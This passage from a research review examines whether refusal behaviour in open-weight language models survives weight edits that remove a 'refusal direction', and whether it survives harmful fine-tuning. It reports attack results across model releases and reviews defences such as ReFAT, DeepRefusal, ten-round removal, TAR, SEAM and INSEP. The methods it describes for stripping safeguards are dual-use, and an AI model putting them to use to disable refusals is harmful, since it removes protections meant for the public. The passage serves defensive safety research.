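Two models produce most of that correlation, which is only about 0.3 among the other six. Young also did not test the abilities of Qwen2.5 or StableLM 2, so it is unclear whether the large divergence made them worse at anything. The edit may have worked badly on them, disturbing their predictions without altering what controlled refusal.

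Yi's loss of 18.8 points in mathematics under one edit is more substantial evidence. Each score had a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the drop was not due to chance. The same edit lowered DeepSeek's mathematics score by 4.5 points and Mistral's by 0.2. The damage to Yi was largely confined to mathematics, since it lost only about 1.5 points on each of two other tests, one of knowledge and one of common sense.

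But two other edits left Yi's math score within two points of the original. Young did not count how many refusals those edits removed, so the loss is only weak evidence that refusal and arithmetic share a mechanism.

What protects a model is the cheapest edit that achieves the attacker's aim. If $R(e)$ is the share of harmful requests the model refuses after edit $e$, and $L(e)$ is the ability it loses, then an attacker who will tolerate a refusal rate of $\rho$ has to pay

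$$C(\rho) = \min_{e:\,R(e)\le\rho} L(e)$$

A large capability loss under one edit gives only an upper limit on the loss needed to reduce refusals, since another edit might do less damage. For Yi, that limit is 18.8 points in mathematics at a refusal rate of 25%, but the loss needed could be close to zero.

Other measurements suggest that removing refusal harms some abilities more than others, and in one test it barely affected knowledge. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) removed the refusal direction from six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and tested each on 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions. Five scores changed by 0.7 points or less. The sixth, for Qwen3 32B, fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, while removing a random direction gave 74.8%.

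*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found larger losses in four models that write out long reasoning before answering. It tested them on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a set of difficult reasoning problems. Ten of the twelve scores fell after the refusal direction was removed, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value. The paper takes this as a sign that refusal and general abilities partly overlap.

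Both results could be right, because small errors add up over a long chain of reasoning. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and an edit lowers that to 98.5%. A question with one step would hardly register the change. With 30 steps that must all be right, the success rate would fall from about 74% to 64%:

$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74, \qquad 0.985^{30} \approx 0.64$$

If something like this happens, the losses need not mean that refusal and reasoning share a particular mechanism, since any small disturbance could have a similar effect. Comparing the results with those for random directions on the long problems would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the loss would be inconvenient for an attacker who needs long and accurate reasoning.

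### Older and newer releases

If developers have been improving their safety training, newer models might keep more refusals after an edit. The developer of one removal method had reported that older methods increasingly fail on the latest models. Young tested this in 2026 on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family. Young used the AI judge WildGuard to count refusals on 972 harmful prompts that had not been used to make the edits.

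The study compared direction-based edits, which remove one or a few refusal directions, with an optimisation-based edit, which adjusts the weights towards an objective without choosing a direction first. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each older and newer model refused. The figures for direction-based edits are averages over three edits, or four in the last row.

| Older → newer release | Before editing | After direction-based edits | After the optimisation-based edit |
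|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | 76.8% → 89.9% | 31.3% → 42.1% | 6.1% → 40.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 88.3% → 89.3% | 61.4% → 66.1% | 26.6% → 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2% → 84.1% | 21.5% → 58.3% | 13.3% → 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 55.7% → 73.6% | 14.5% → 13.2% | 4.9% → 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | 72.1% → 88.5% | 24.8% → 42.1% | 4.7% → 18.9% |

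The newer models did not consistently keep more refusals than the older ones. With direction-based edits, the change in refusals kept from the older release to the newer one ranged from −1 point in Mistral Small to +37 in OLMo. With the optimisation-based edit, it ranged from −26 points in Gemma to +34 in the larger Qwen pair. The newer Gemma model was slightly harder to edit than the older one with direction-based methods, but far easier with the optimisation-based method.

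Most of these changes could be run-to-run variation. Young estimated that variation from the $n = 10$ edits repeated on the small Qwen pair. If $d_i$ is the difference in residual refusal between the two runs of edit $i$, the standard deviation for a single run is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2} \approx 9.2 \text{ points}$$

An average over $m$ edits varies less than a single result, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. For the three direction-based edits, this is about 7.5 points, so the OLMo increase of 37 points is roughly five standard deviations. For the single optimisation-based edit, it is about 13 points, so the Gemma decrease is only two standard deviations.

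This assumes that the variation is the same at every refusal rate. Young also tried assuming that it is largest near 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. The increase in OLMo was the only change in either class that clearly exceeded the variation under both assumptions. In the small Qwen pair, rerunning the optimisation-based edit with a different seed reduced the increase from 14 points to zero. Young estimated the variation in much larger models from ten repeated edits of small ones, so the uncertainty could be larger or smaller than Young calculated.

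### The one clear increase

The OLMo pair is the best evidence in the study that a newer release can resist some edits better. The two models refused almost equally often before the edits, so a higher starting point doesn't explain the difference. All three direction-based edits left more refusals in Olmo 3.1 than in the older model, by 14 to 61 points. The share of original refusals that survived rose by 43 points. The judge, WildGuard, shares a developer and some training prompts with the OLMo models, but a second judge from another company also found an increase, of 32 points.

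Both generations of OLMo go through the same three stages, so the difference between them must come from something else in the data, the models or the training. It does not support the idea that more stages make refusal deeper. Following Labunets, Young mentions more varied refusal openings as one possible mechanism, but did not measure how many directions refusal occupied in either model.

Olmo 3.1 resisted direction-based edits, but its refusals were not hard to remove with other kinds of edit. After the optimisation-based edit, it refused 10.8% of harmful prompts, slightly fewer than OLMo 2 did. Young also tested an edited version of Olmo 3.1 that someone else had published. That version refused only 0.7%, and its average ability was within one point of the original's.

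The Gemma 4 results show even more clearly that an auditor who tries only one edit could wrongly conclude that refusal is embedded very deeply. One direction-based edit had no useful effect, with the model refusing 89.3% of harmful prompts before it and 90.1% after. The optimisation-based edit reduced refusals to 0.6%. It lowered scores by at most 4.2 points on average across five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following, since that was the largest average loss among the study's 42 main edited models. The tests were run with the models' reasoning switched off, so losses on long problems could be larger.

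Published edits also removed more refusal than Young's on some other models. Young tested eight published edited models, made from five of the originals, and four refused less than Young's best version of the same original. For Qwen3.8 27B, the refusal rate was 1.4% with the published edit and 14.0% with Young's best. Young had restricted both the search for each edit and how far it could change the model, so the percentages in the table are upper limits on how much refusal would survive a determined attacker.

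### Starting rates and prompt sources

In three of the five pairs, the newer original refused noticeably more harmful prompts before any editing. To allow for this, Young subtracted the change in the originals from the change in the edited models:

$$\text{adjusted change} = (R^{\text{edited}}_{\text{new}} - R^{\text{edited}}_{\text{old}}) - (R^{\text{original}}_{\text{new}} - R^{\text{original}}_{\text{old}})$$

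For Mistral Small and the direction-based edits, the first bracket is −1.2 points and the second is +17.9, so the adjusted change is about −19 points. The newer Mistral had learned to refuse many more prompts, and the edits removed nearly all of that gain. In the larger Qwen pair, the adjustment turns an apparent increase of 11 points into a decrease of about 2.

Subtraction can exaggerate the effect when an edit removes almost all refusal, because if both models end near zero, the newer one will appear to have lost more. Retention avoids much of this problem. After direction-based edits, retention rose by 43 points in OLMo and 13.5 in the small Qwen pair, and changed by less than 7 points in the others. Only the OLMo increase was clearly larger than run-to-run variation.

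The results also depended on what the prompts asked for. Young compiled 200 of the 972 prompts, all requests for malicious code, and took the other 772 from four public test sets. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma kept 49 points more refusals than the older one on the code prompts, but 7 points fewer on the public prompts. In OLMo, the increase was 45 points on the public prompts and 5 on the code prompts. So "how deep" refusal is can differ between kinds of harm, even within one model. A developer might put more effort into refusals about code, or the edit might miss whatever distinguishes code requests from the prompts used to make the edit.

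### Why release date is not a training recipe

The models in each of the five pairs came out 9 to 23 months apart, and in that time their developers changed the pretraining data, size, architecture and safety training together. Young's study can therefore show whether a particular newer model kept more refusals, but not whether multi-stage RLHF or any other method caused the difference.

Newer models have not necessarily had more preference training. The small Qwen3 models, for example, learned largely by imitating bigger models rather than through another round of human feedback. Young points out that newer models may also have trained on the public test prompts. That would raise their refusal rates on those prompts without changing how they store refusal.

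Architecture can affect how much refusal remains after a weight edit, even if two models learned to refuse in exactly the same way. Both Gemma models and both OLMo models rescale the output of each attention or MLP module before adding it to the residual stream, multiplying each number by its own learned factor. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 1), and an edited module writes (1, −1), which has no component in that direction. If the rescaling doubles the first number, the residual stream receives (2, −1), which has a small component in the refusal direction. Some of the refusal signal can therefore survive the edit for reasons unrelated to safety training.

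To measure the effect of the rescaling, Young adjusted one direction-based edit to account for it. The adjusted edit lowered the refusal rate further in all four models, by about 4 points in Gemma 2, 20 in Gemma 4, 3 in OLMo 2 and nearly 8 in Olmo 3.1. For Gemma, this turned a small difference between the releases into a large one, with the older model keeping more refusals. For OLMo, 57 points of the original 61-point increase remained, so the rescaling explains little of that pair's result.

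The adjusted edit also lowered Gemma 4's score on one programming test by 53 points. This damage must have come largely from the edit itself rather than from strong entanglement between refusal and programming, because the optimisation-based edit removed far more refusals from the same model with much less damage.

Other architectural changes are harder to correct for. The newer Qwen models mix two kinds of attention. Mistral Small went from 56 layers to 40, and the newer model in the small Qwen pair has about 4 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. Young also did not measure how far later layers compensated for the edits in any model.

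A July 2026 study of 24 open models, which Young cites, found that the type of safety training and the architecture best predicted how susceptible a model was to refusal removal. This suggests that training matters, but developers tend to reuse both an architecture and a training recipe across a family of models, so it is hard to separate their effects by comparing released models.

### One small model, six sets of training data

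A cleaner comparison keeps the model fixed and changes only its training. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) came closest to this in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*. They used six published versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2, which had the same architecture but different safety measures in their pretraining data.

The measures were filtering out unsafe text, rewriting unsafe text as educational or cautionary material, adding labels to harmful content, and adding example refusals. Agnihotri and colleagues gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, both normally and with a refusal-related direction removed. They did the same with four ordinary chat models, for a total of 20 systems and 2,000 responses. The edit changed the models' activations as they ran, not their stored weights.

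OpenAI's GPT-5 classified which responses were refusals. Two people also labelled 200 responses to ten of the prompts. They agreed on 195, and GPT-5's refusal counts for each system correlated with theirs at about 0.98. This makes GPT-5's counts more trustworthy than counts from a phrase search, although the human check covered only five harmful prompts.

| Safety measures in pretraining | Refusals of harmful prompts after the edit |
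|---|---|
| None | Fell |
| Filtering | Fell |
| Filtering and rewriting | Fell for many prompts, from the highest starting rate |
| Filtering, rewriting and example refusals | Fell less |
| Filtering, rewriting and labels | Changed little |
| All four | Changed least, and most prompts still refused |

The version with filtered and rewritten data refused more harmful prompts than any other version before the edit, but lost many of those refusals afterwards. Lu and colleagues found something similar when they trained two copies of OLMo 2 further. The copies had refused about equally often, but one lost fewer refusals. In both experiments, pretraining data affected how well a model's refusals lasted, and its initial refusal rate was a poor guide to this.

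Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach, but their six versions do not test this directly, because every version trained on example refusals also used filtering and rewriting. Adding refusals to filtered and rewritten data made the model more resistant. The ordinary SmolLM2 chat model's refusals did fall sharply, but it differs from the other versions in more than one way. The results more strongly support the conclusion that combining several measures worked better than filtering and rewriting alone.

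The differences between neighbouring versions are also uncertain. With 50 harmful prompts, a refusal rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 63%. The difference between a model that lost many refusals and one that lost almost none is probably real, but the order of the more resistant versions could be due to chance.

A bigger concern is that a model might have resisted the edit because the edit missed its refusal direction, not because refusal was spread out. Agnihotri and colleagues describe subtracting each group's own average before looking for the main axis of variation, which removes the difference between averages that defines the usual refusal direction. Their edit still suppressed refusals in many models, so it evidently affected something relevant to refusal.

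The results for the ordinary chat models make this possibility hard to dismiss. Llama 3.3 70B lost the most refusals, GLM-4 9B lost fewer, and Qwen3 14B lost none. Qwen3 had no special safety pretraining that would explain this, and other edits have removed most refusals from Qwen3 8B. The 14B model's apparent resistance may be specific to this edit, like that of Gemma 4, which kept almost all its refusals after one edit and very few after another.

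Agnihotri and colleagues attribute the durability of some versions to the combined data, which they say spreads safety cues across more of the model's internal representation. Like Young, they inferred this from refusal counts and did not measure the number of directions or the spread over parameters. The SmolLM2 comparison is still by far the stronger evidence that training can affect durability, because the versions share an architecture. To test the three methods in the same way, researchers would need to release similar sets of models that differ in their rounds of RLHF, constitutional training or red-teaming, and then try several kinds of edit on each.

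## Training designed to make refusal survive weight edits

Some researchers have trained models to keep refusing after someone tampers with them. Their experiments are the most direct test of whether refusal can be stored in a way that makes it harder to remove, because the researchers try to change how a network stores refusal and then measure how well attempts to remove it work. Most of the experiments add a short stage of training to a released chat model, so the original model can serve as a comparison.

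### Refusals that explain themselves

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that ordinary refusals are easy to remove because they are short and all alike. They had GPT-4o write a longer refusal to each of 4,289 harmful prompts. Each response gives a neutral overview of the topic, refuses, and then explains why the request is unethical. When asked how to spoof email addresses for phishing, a model trained on these responses explains what email spoofing is, declines to give techniques, and mentions identity theft and financial loss.

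The researchers added 5,711 ordinary question-and-answer pairs and fine-tuned three chat models on the mixture. They then edited the weights of the original and retrained models to remove each one's refusal direction, and gave them 550 harmful questions. The last two columns give the points each model lost on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because of the edit:

| Model | Original: refusals before → after | Retrained: refusals before → after | Original: MMLU loss | Retrained: MMLU loss |
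|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% → 20.7% | 100.0% → 92.7% | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100.0% → 90.9% | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100.0% → 96.7% | 1.3 | 5.2 |

The edit lowered refusals by 78 to 80 points in the original models and by at most 9 in the retrained ones. Retraining lowered MMLU scores by about one point. In two of the three models, the edit also did more damage to other abilities after retraining, which suggests refusal had become more entangled with them.

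Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals spread the signal over more dimensions, but they measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, not the number of dimensions. The edit shrank this distance less in the retrained models. However, distance can't fully explain how often an edited model refuses. In Llama 2, the edited original had a larger distance than the edited retrained model (83 compared with 61) but refused far less.

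More seriously, the researchers trained no copy of the model on the same prompts with short refusals. Some of the gain could therefore come from the extra refusal training, and some from varied openings, because each overview starts with its own topic and Labunets found that varied openings weaken removal. The AI judge also sorted answers into safe and unsafe, so an answer that gave the harmless overview and then stopped would presumably have counted as a refusal. The researchers did not measure over-refusal.

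### Practising refusal with the main signal removed

A more direct approach is to train the model to refuse while its refusal direction is removed. If this worked, model A from the earlier example would become something like model B, which still refuses once the diagonal is gone.

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that four different kinds of prompt attack all shifted a model's activations in roughly the opposite direction to refusal. When they restored the refusal component to its usual value, the attacks mostly stopped working. Removing the refusal direction during training could therefore simulate many attacks at once, without a compute-intensive search for prompts.

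Their method, ReFAT, recalculates the refusal direction at each layer every few training steps, because the direction moves as the weights change. On each harmful request, it removes the direction with probability $p$ while the model learns to produce a refusal:

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x, h-r)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x, h)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x, h)\big]$$

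Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the desired answer, $h$ is the model's activations and $h - r$ is those activations with the refusal direction removed. The last term keeps the model useful on harmless requests. Strengthening the refusal direction does not improve the first term, because training removes that direction, so the model has to learn another way to refuse. The direction is removed only during training, not when people use the finished model.

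Yu and colleagues trained each model on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, plus 150 harmless ones that sound risky. They also trained a copy on the same data without ever removing the direction. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each version answered harmfully once its refusal direction was removed:

| Version | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original chat model | 53.3% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
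| Same data, direction left in place | 50.8% | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| R2D2 (trained on optimised attack prompts) | 43.9% | 44.6% | not tested |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | 21.1% | 18.8% |

Training on more refusal examples hardly protected Llama 3 against attempts to remove refusal, though it halved their success rate in Gemma. Lan and colleagues also studied R2D2, an adversarial training method much like automated red-teaming, and found that about 44% of attempts still succeeded in each model. Training the models to refuse with the refusal direction removed worked far better.

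ReFAT also did little harm to the model's other abilities. Llama 3's MMLU score fell from 65.9% to 65.2% and its conversation score from 7.24 to 6.98 out of 10, and the model answered as many harmless but risky-sounding requests as before. ReFAT needs about 1.5 times the forward computation of ordinary fine-tuning, while R2D2 needs more than 2,500 times as much as ordinary fine-tuning. Some attacks still worked, mostly prompts that pushed the model into another language or into slang. Yu and colleagues think this is because they had estimated the refusal direction from requests in standard English.

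### How often to remove it

DeepRefusal, Xie and colleagues' method of training models with the refusal direction randomly switched off, differs from ReFAT in two main ways. It fixes one direction before training starts, and it adds harmful openings that the model has to recover from. Xie and colleagues tried recalculating the direction as ReFAT does, but found the results unstable. A version of Llama 3 8B trained that way still gave harmful answers 75.8% of the time once its refusal direction was removed.

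At layer $l$ and token $t$, DeepRefusal changes the activation as follows:

$$h'_{l,t} = h_{l,t} - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} h_{l,t})$$

where $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are random switches, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and both have to be 1 for anything to happen. With $p = 0.5$, the model loses the direction at about a quarter of the places where it could. The loss is

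$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x', y'_{\le k};\,h')\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x;\,h')\big]$$

The first part trains the model to give the refusal $y$ after a harmful request $x'$ and the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $y'$. The second part trains it on ordinary answers and refusals. Xie and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2.

They varied $p$ in Llama 3 8B while keeping the data the same:

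| $p$ | Places affected ($p^2$) | Harmful answers, direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Together with the ReFAT control, this is the strongest support for the third premise. The examples are identical in every row, so the drop from about 75% to 3% must come from how the model was trained to refuse. The drop is quite sudden, perhaps because the model can recover the signal from other layers and tokens when the direction is removed from only some of them. Raising $p$ further gains almost nothing and makes the model refuse many more harmless requests.

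The main DeepRefusal model also lost some quality. Its scores fell from 6.89 to 5.94 on conversation and from 75.4% to 72.4% on school mathematics, while its general knowledge hardly changed. Most of the drop in conversation came from the additional refusal training, since training on the same data without removal lowered the score to 6.27.

### One direction after another

A model that learns to refuse without one direction might come to rely on another. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by repeating the process for ten rounds. In each round, they found a direction that controlled refusal, removed it along with every direction from earlier rounds, and trained the model to refuse again. A KL penalty kept the model close to the original on harmless requests.

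Removing all ten directions from the resulting version of Llama 3 8B raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. Coalson and Hong also trained a variant by removing only the newest direction in each round. It also had several directions that could each trigger refusal, but removing all ten raised its rate of harmful answers to 97%. So a model can have many refusal directions without real redundancy, as Young warned. Redundancy seems to require training the model to refuse with all of them removed.

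The 1% figure applies only to directions found during training. When the researchers used optimisation to search the finished model for a new direction, removing that direction alone produced harmful answers 17.0% of the time. The table compares this result with other defences on the same model. "Averaged" is the usual refusal direction, computed from averages, and "optimised" is the one found by search. Both are computed separately for each model.

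| Version of Llama 3 8B | Harmful answers, averaged direction removed | Harmful answers, optimised direction removed | Risky-sounding harmless requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 92.0% | 93.0% | 98% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 2.0% | 16.0% | 26% |
| Latent adversarial training | 51.5% | 23.5% | 60% |
| DeepRefusal | 16.0% | 37.5% | 70% |
| Ten rounds of removal | 0.0% | 17.0% | 92% |

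DeepRefusal did much worse here than in its developers' own test, where removing the direction worked 0.2% of the time. They also tried directions built in four other ways, and none worked more than 1.3% of the time.

In the recovery training row, Llama 3 8B looks nearly immune, although Xie and colleagues found that this kind of training left it almost as vulnerable as before. This is probably because the trained model refused almost anything that looked suspicious, and some of that caution survived the removal. It answered only 26% of the risky-sounding harmless requests, as the last column shows. Gemma 2 9B answered all of those requests after the same training, and removing the averaged direction still worked 42.5% of the time. Only 50 of these harmless requests were tested, but the differences are large.

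The ten-round method has the best overall results of these defences on Llama 3, considering both how well refusals survive weight edits and how many harmless requests the model still answers. However, it made Llama 2 7B answer fewer harmless requests that sound risky (46%, down from 72%).

### Defences against fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training aims at a different threat, an attacker who trains the model further on harmful examples. One well-known method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), simulates several steps of such an attack during training and then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy still prefers refusals:

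$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after the simulated fine-tuning. A second loss protects ordinary abilities.

SEAM, another method, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary ones. An attacker who takes a small step of size $\eta$ towards harmful answers changes the ordinary loss by about

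$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, g_h \cdot g_b$$

SEAM deliberately entangles harmful training with ordinary performance. It trains the model so that the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, $g_h$, and the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks, $g_b$, point in opposite directions, which makes $g_h \cdot g_b$ negative. Each training step towards harmful answers then raises the ordinary loss, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks.

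In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that these safeguards offered little protection against simpler edits. This is not very surprising, because both losses target the path fine-tuning takes through the weights, which a direct edit doesn't have to follow. In the same study, the safeguards also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score, from 68.0% to 47.4% with TAR and to 63.0% with SEAM.

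Kuo and colleagues then proposed training against a simulated edit instead. On Gemma 3 1B, this lowered the rate of harmful answers after an edit from 93% to 49%, but the share of harmless instructions the model refused rose from zero to 11%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the rate after an edit from 99% to 65% but made no difference to fine-tuning, which still worked about 77% of the time. Training can therefore make refusal harder to remove by editing without making it harder to remove by fine-tuning, so anyone who calls refusal "deeper" needs to specify which kind of change it withstands.

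### A defence can fit one edit

The main objection to all this work is that a defence may defeat only one way of estimating the refusal direction. An attacker with the weights can try again as many times as they like, using different prompts, a different layer or a different method.

A small controlled study shows that a single test can be misleading. In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B so that harmful and harmless requests would have similar average activations, while keeping its predictions close to the original's. They then removed directions one after another from each model until it clearly refused fewer than 30% of harmful requests. This took 4 directions for the original model and 11 for the trained one.

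The defence did not hold when the search for directions covered every layer instead of most of them. The trained model then reached the threshold after 3 directions, while the original had not reached it after 20. Training seems to have moved the vulnerable signal to layers the first search skipped. The method also failed to help on a small Qwen model, which reached the threshold after 1 direction instead of 2. Merchan and colleagues tested only one trained copy for each condition, so the exact counts may not mean much, but the reversal is hard to dismiss.

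Some defences are explicitly designed to mislead the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) adds a false signal so that the edit removes the decoy and leaves refusal in place. Truong's *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) disguises the refusal signal and corrects later layers so they can still use it. This raised refusal after an edit by 2.2 points in Llama 3 8B and 14.7 in Gemma 2 9B. These methods might hinder a standard attack, but they hide refusal rather than embed it more deeply.

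Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, accept the objection and try to weaken whatever the estimate depends on. They measure how well a direction separates the two kinds of request:

$$d = \frac{(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{harmful}} + \sigma^2_{\text{harmless}}}$$

where each $\mu$ is a group's average position along the refusal direction and each $\sigma^2$ is its variance. If the averages are 10 and 2 and both variances are 4, $d$ is 8. If training moves the averages to 6 and 5, it falls to about 0.13. INSEP lowers $d$ across many layers while training the model to keep its refusals and its ordinary answers. It recalculates the direction at every step and concentrates on the prompts that are still easiest to separate.

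Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using four kinds of weight edit and one attack that supplies the start of the answer. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and combines measures of resistance to harm, coherence, directness, over-refusal and retained knowledge. The best defence, INSEP, averaged 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the next best and 0.47 for the undefended models.

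ReFAT averaged only 0.39. On Qwen2.5 7B, it made the model more harmful under attack, with an average harm score of 0.70 compared with 0.50 for the original model. Coalson and Hong left it out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its results, and Merchan and colleagues found that it made a small Llama model refuse more than 20% of harmless requests, up from 7.8%. These were new implementations, often on different models, so they don't refute the original experiment, but they make its low numbers look much less dependable.

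The same objection applies to INSEP, because Brugere and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model. This kind of attack exposed the remaining weakness in the ten-round method. *Fool's Gold* (2026) identifies the same problem in earlier evaluations, which can be misleading unless the attack is derived again for the defended model under a clearly stated threat model.

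These methods also leave the model's harmful knowledge in place. Kuo and colleagues argue that a defence built on refusal will stay exploitable as long as that knowledge remains, because any attack that gets past the refusal recovers it. Deleting the knowledge would be a better defence in principle, but it is difficult too. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making deletion last withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

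### What a higher cost buys

The usual reply is that a defence doesn't have to be perfect. Brugere and colleagues claim only that INSEP makes certain attacks harder. If removing refusals takes a specialist a week rather than an amateur an afternoon, fewer people will manage it.

This is true, but it matters less for downloadable models. Making refusals harder to remove would deter many people if each had to edit their own copy, but one skilled person can do the work and publish the result for everyone else to download. The protection therefore depends on how much effort the edit takes the most capable person willing to share it, which may not be very much. The extra effort could still delay publication or keep edited versions of less popular models from appearing at all.

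Any ability lost when refusal is removed is also missing from every copy of the edited model. For open weights, then, entangling refusal with useful abilities may protect better than spreading it over extra directions. The extended-refusal experiment hints at this effect, since two of the three edited models lost about five points on MMLU, but they would still be useful to most people. A different edit might also avoid the loss, as happened with Yi's mathematics.

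Developers rarely publish the evidence needed to judge whether refusals survive weight edits. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models contain no tampering tests. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends worst-case testing across fine-tuning, direct weight edits and other changes. It warns that current safeguards typically fail across this range of changes.

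### What ordinary safety training leaves out

The specialised methods borrow a good deal from ordinary safety training. The table sets them beside the three methods in the original claim:

| Training | Explained refusals | Repeated search for failures | Refusal practised with its direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage RLHF | Not by design | Partly, through new comparisons | No |
| Constitutional AI | Yes | Not by design | No |
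| Iterative red-teaming | Not by design | Yes, among prompts | No |
| Extended refusals | Yes | No | No |
| ReFAT | Not by design | Yes, the direction is recalculated | Yes |
| DeepRefusal | Not by design | No, the direction is fixed | Yes |
| Ten rounds of removal | Not by design | Yes, a new direction each round | Yes |

Constitutional AI has the most in common with extended refusals, since both teach a model to give objections specific to the request. If these explanations made extended refusals durable, constitutional AI might provide some of the same benefit. But extended refusals also follow a fixed structure and introduce the topic before refusing, and nobody has tested which of these features makes them durable.

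Red-teaming and the ten-round method both repeatedly look for a weakness and train against it. But a red team searches for prompts that get past the model's refusals, whereas the ten-round method attacks the refusal signal itself. R2D2 had only a modest effect in the ReFAT experiments, which suggests that this difference matters a lot.

RLHF is the least like these methods. Coalson and Hong point out that SFT and RLHF do not constrain how a model structures refusal internally. Further rounds of the same training therefore do not encourage backup refusal mechanisms to form.

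A developer could add this kind of training to an ordinary safety training process, and ReFAT's modest computing needs suggest that it would be affordable. But these experiments all started from finished chat models with at most 14 billion parameters. They don't show how well it would work if a developer included it from the first stage of safety training, or used it on a model large enough to be dangerous without its refusals.
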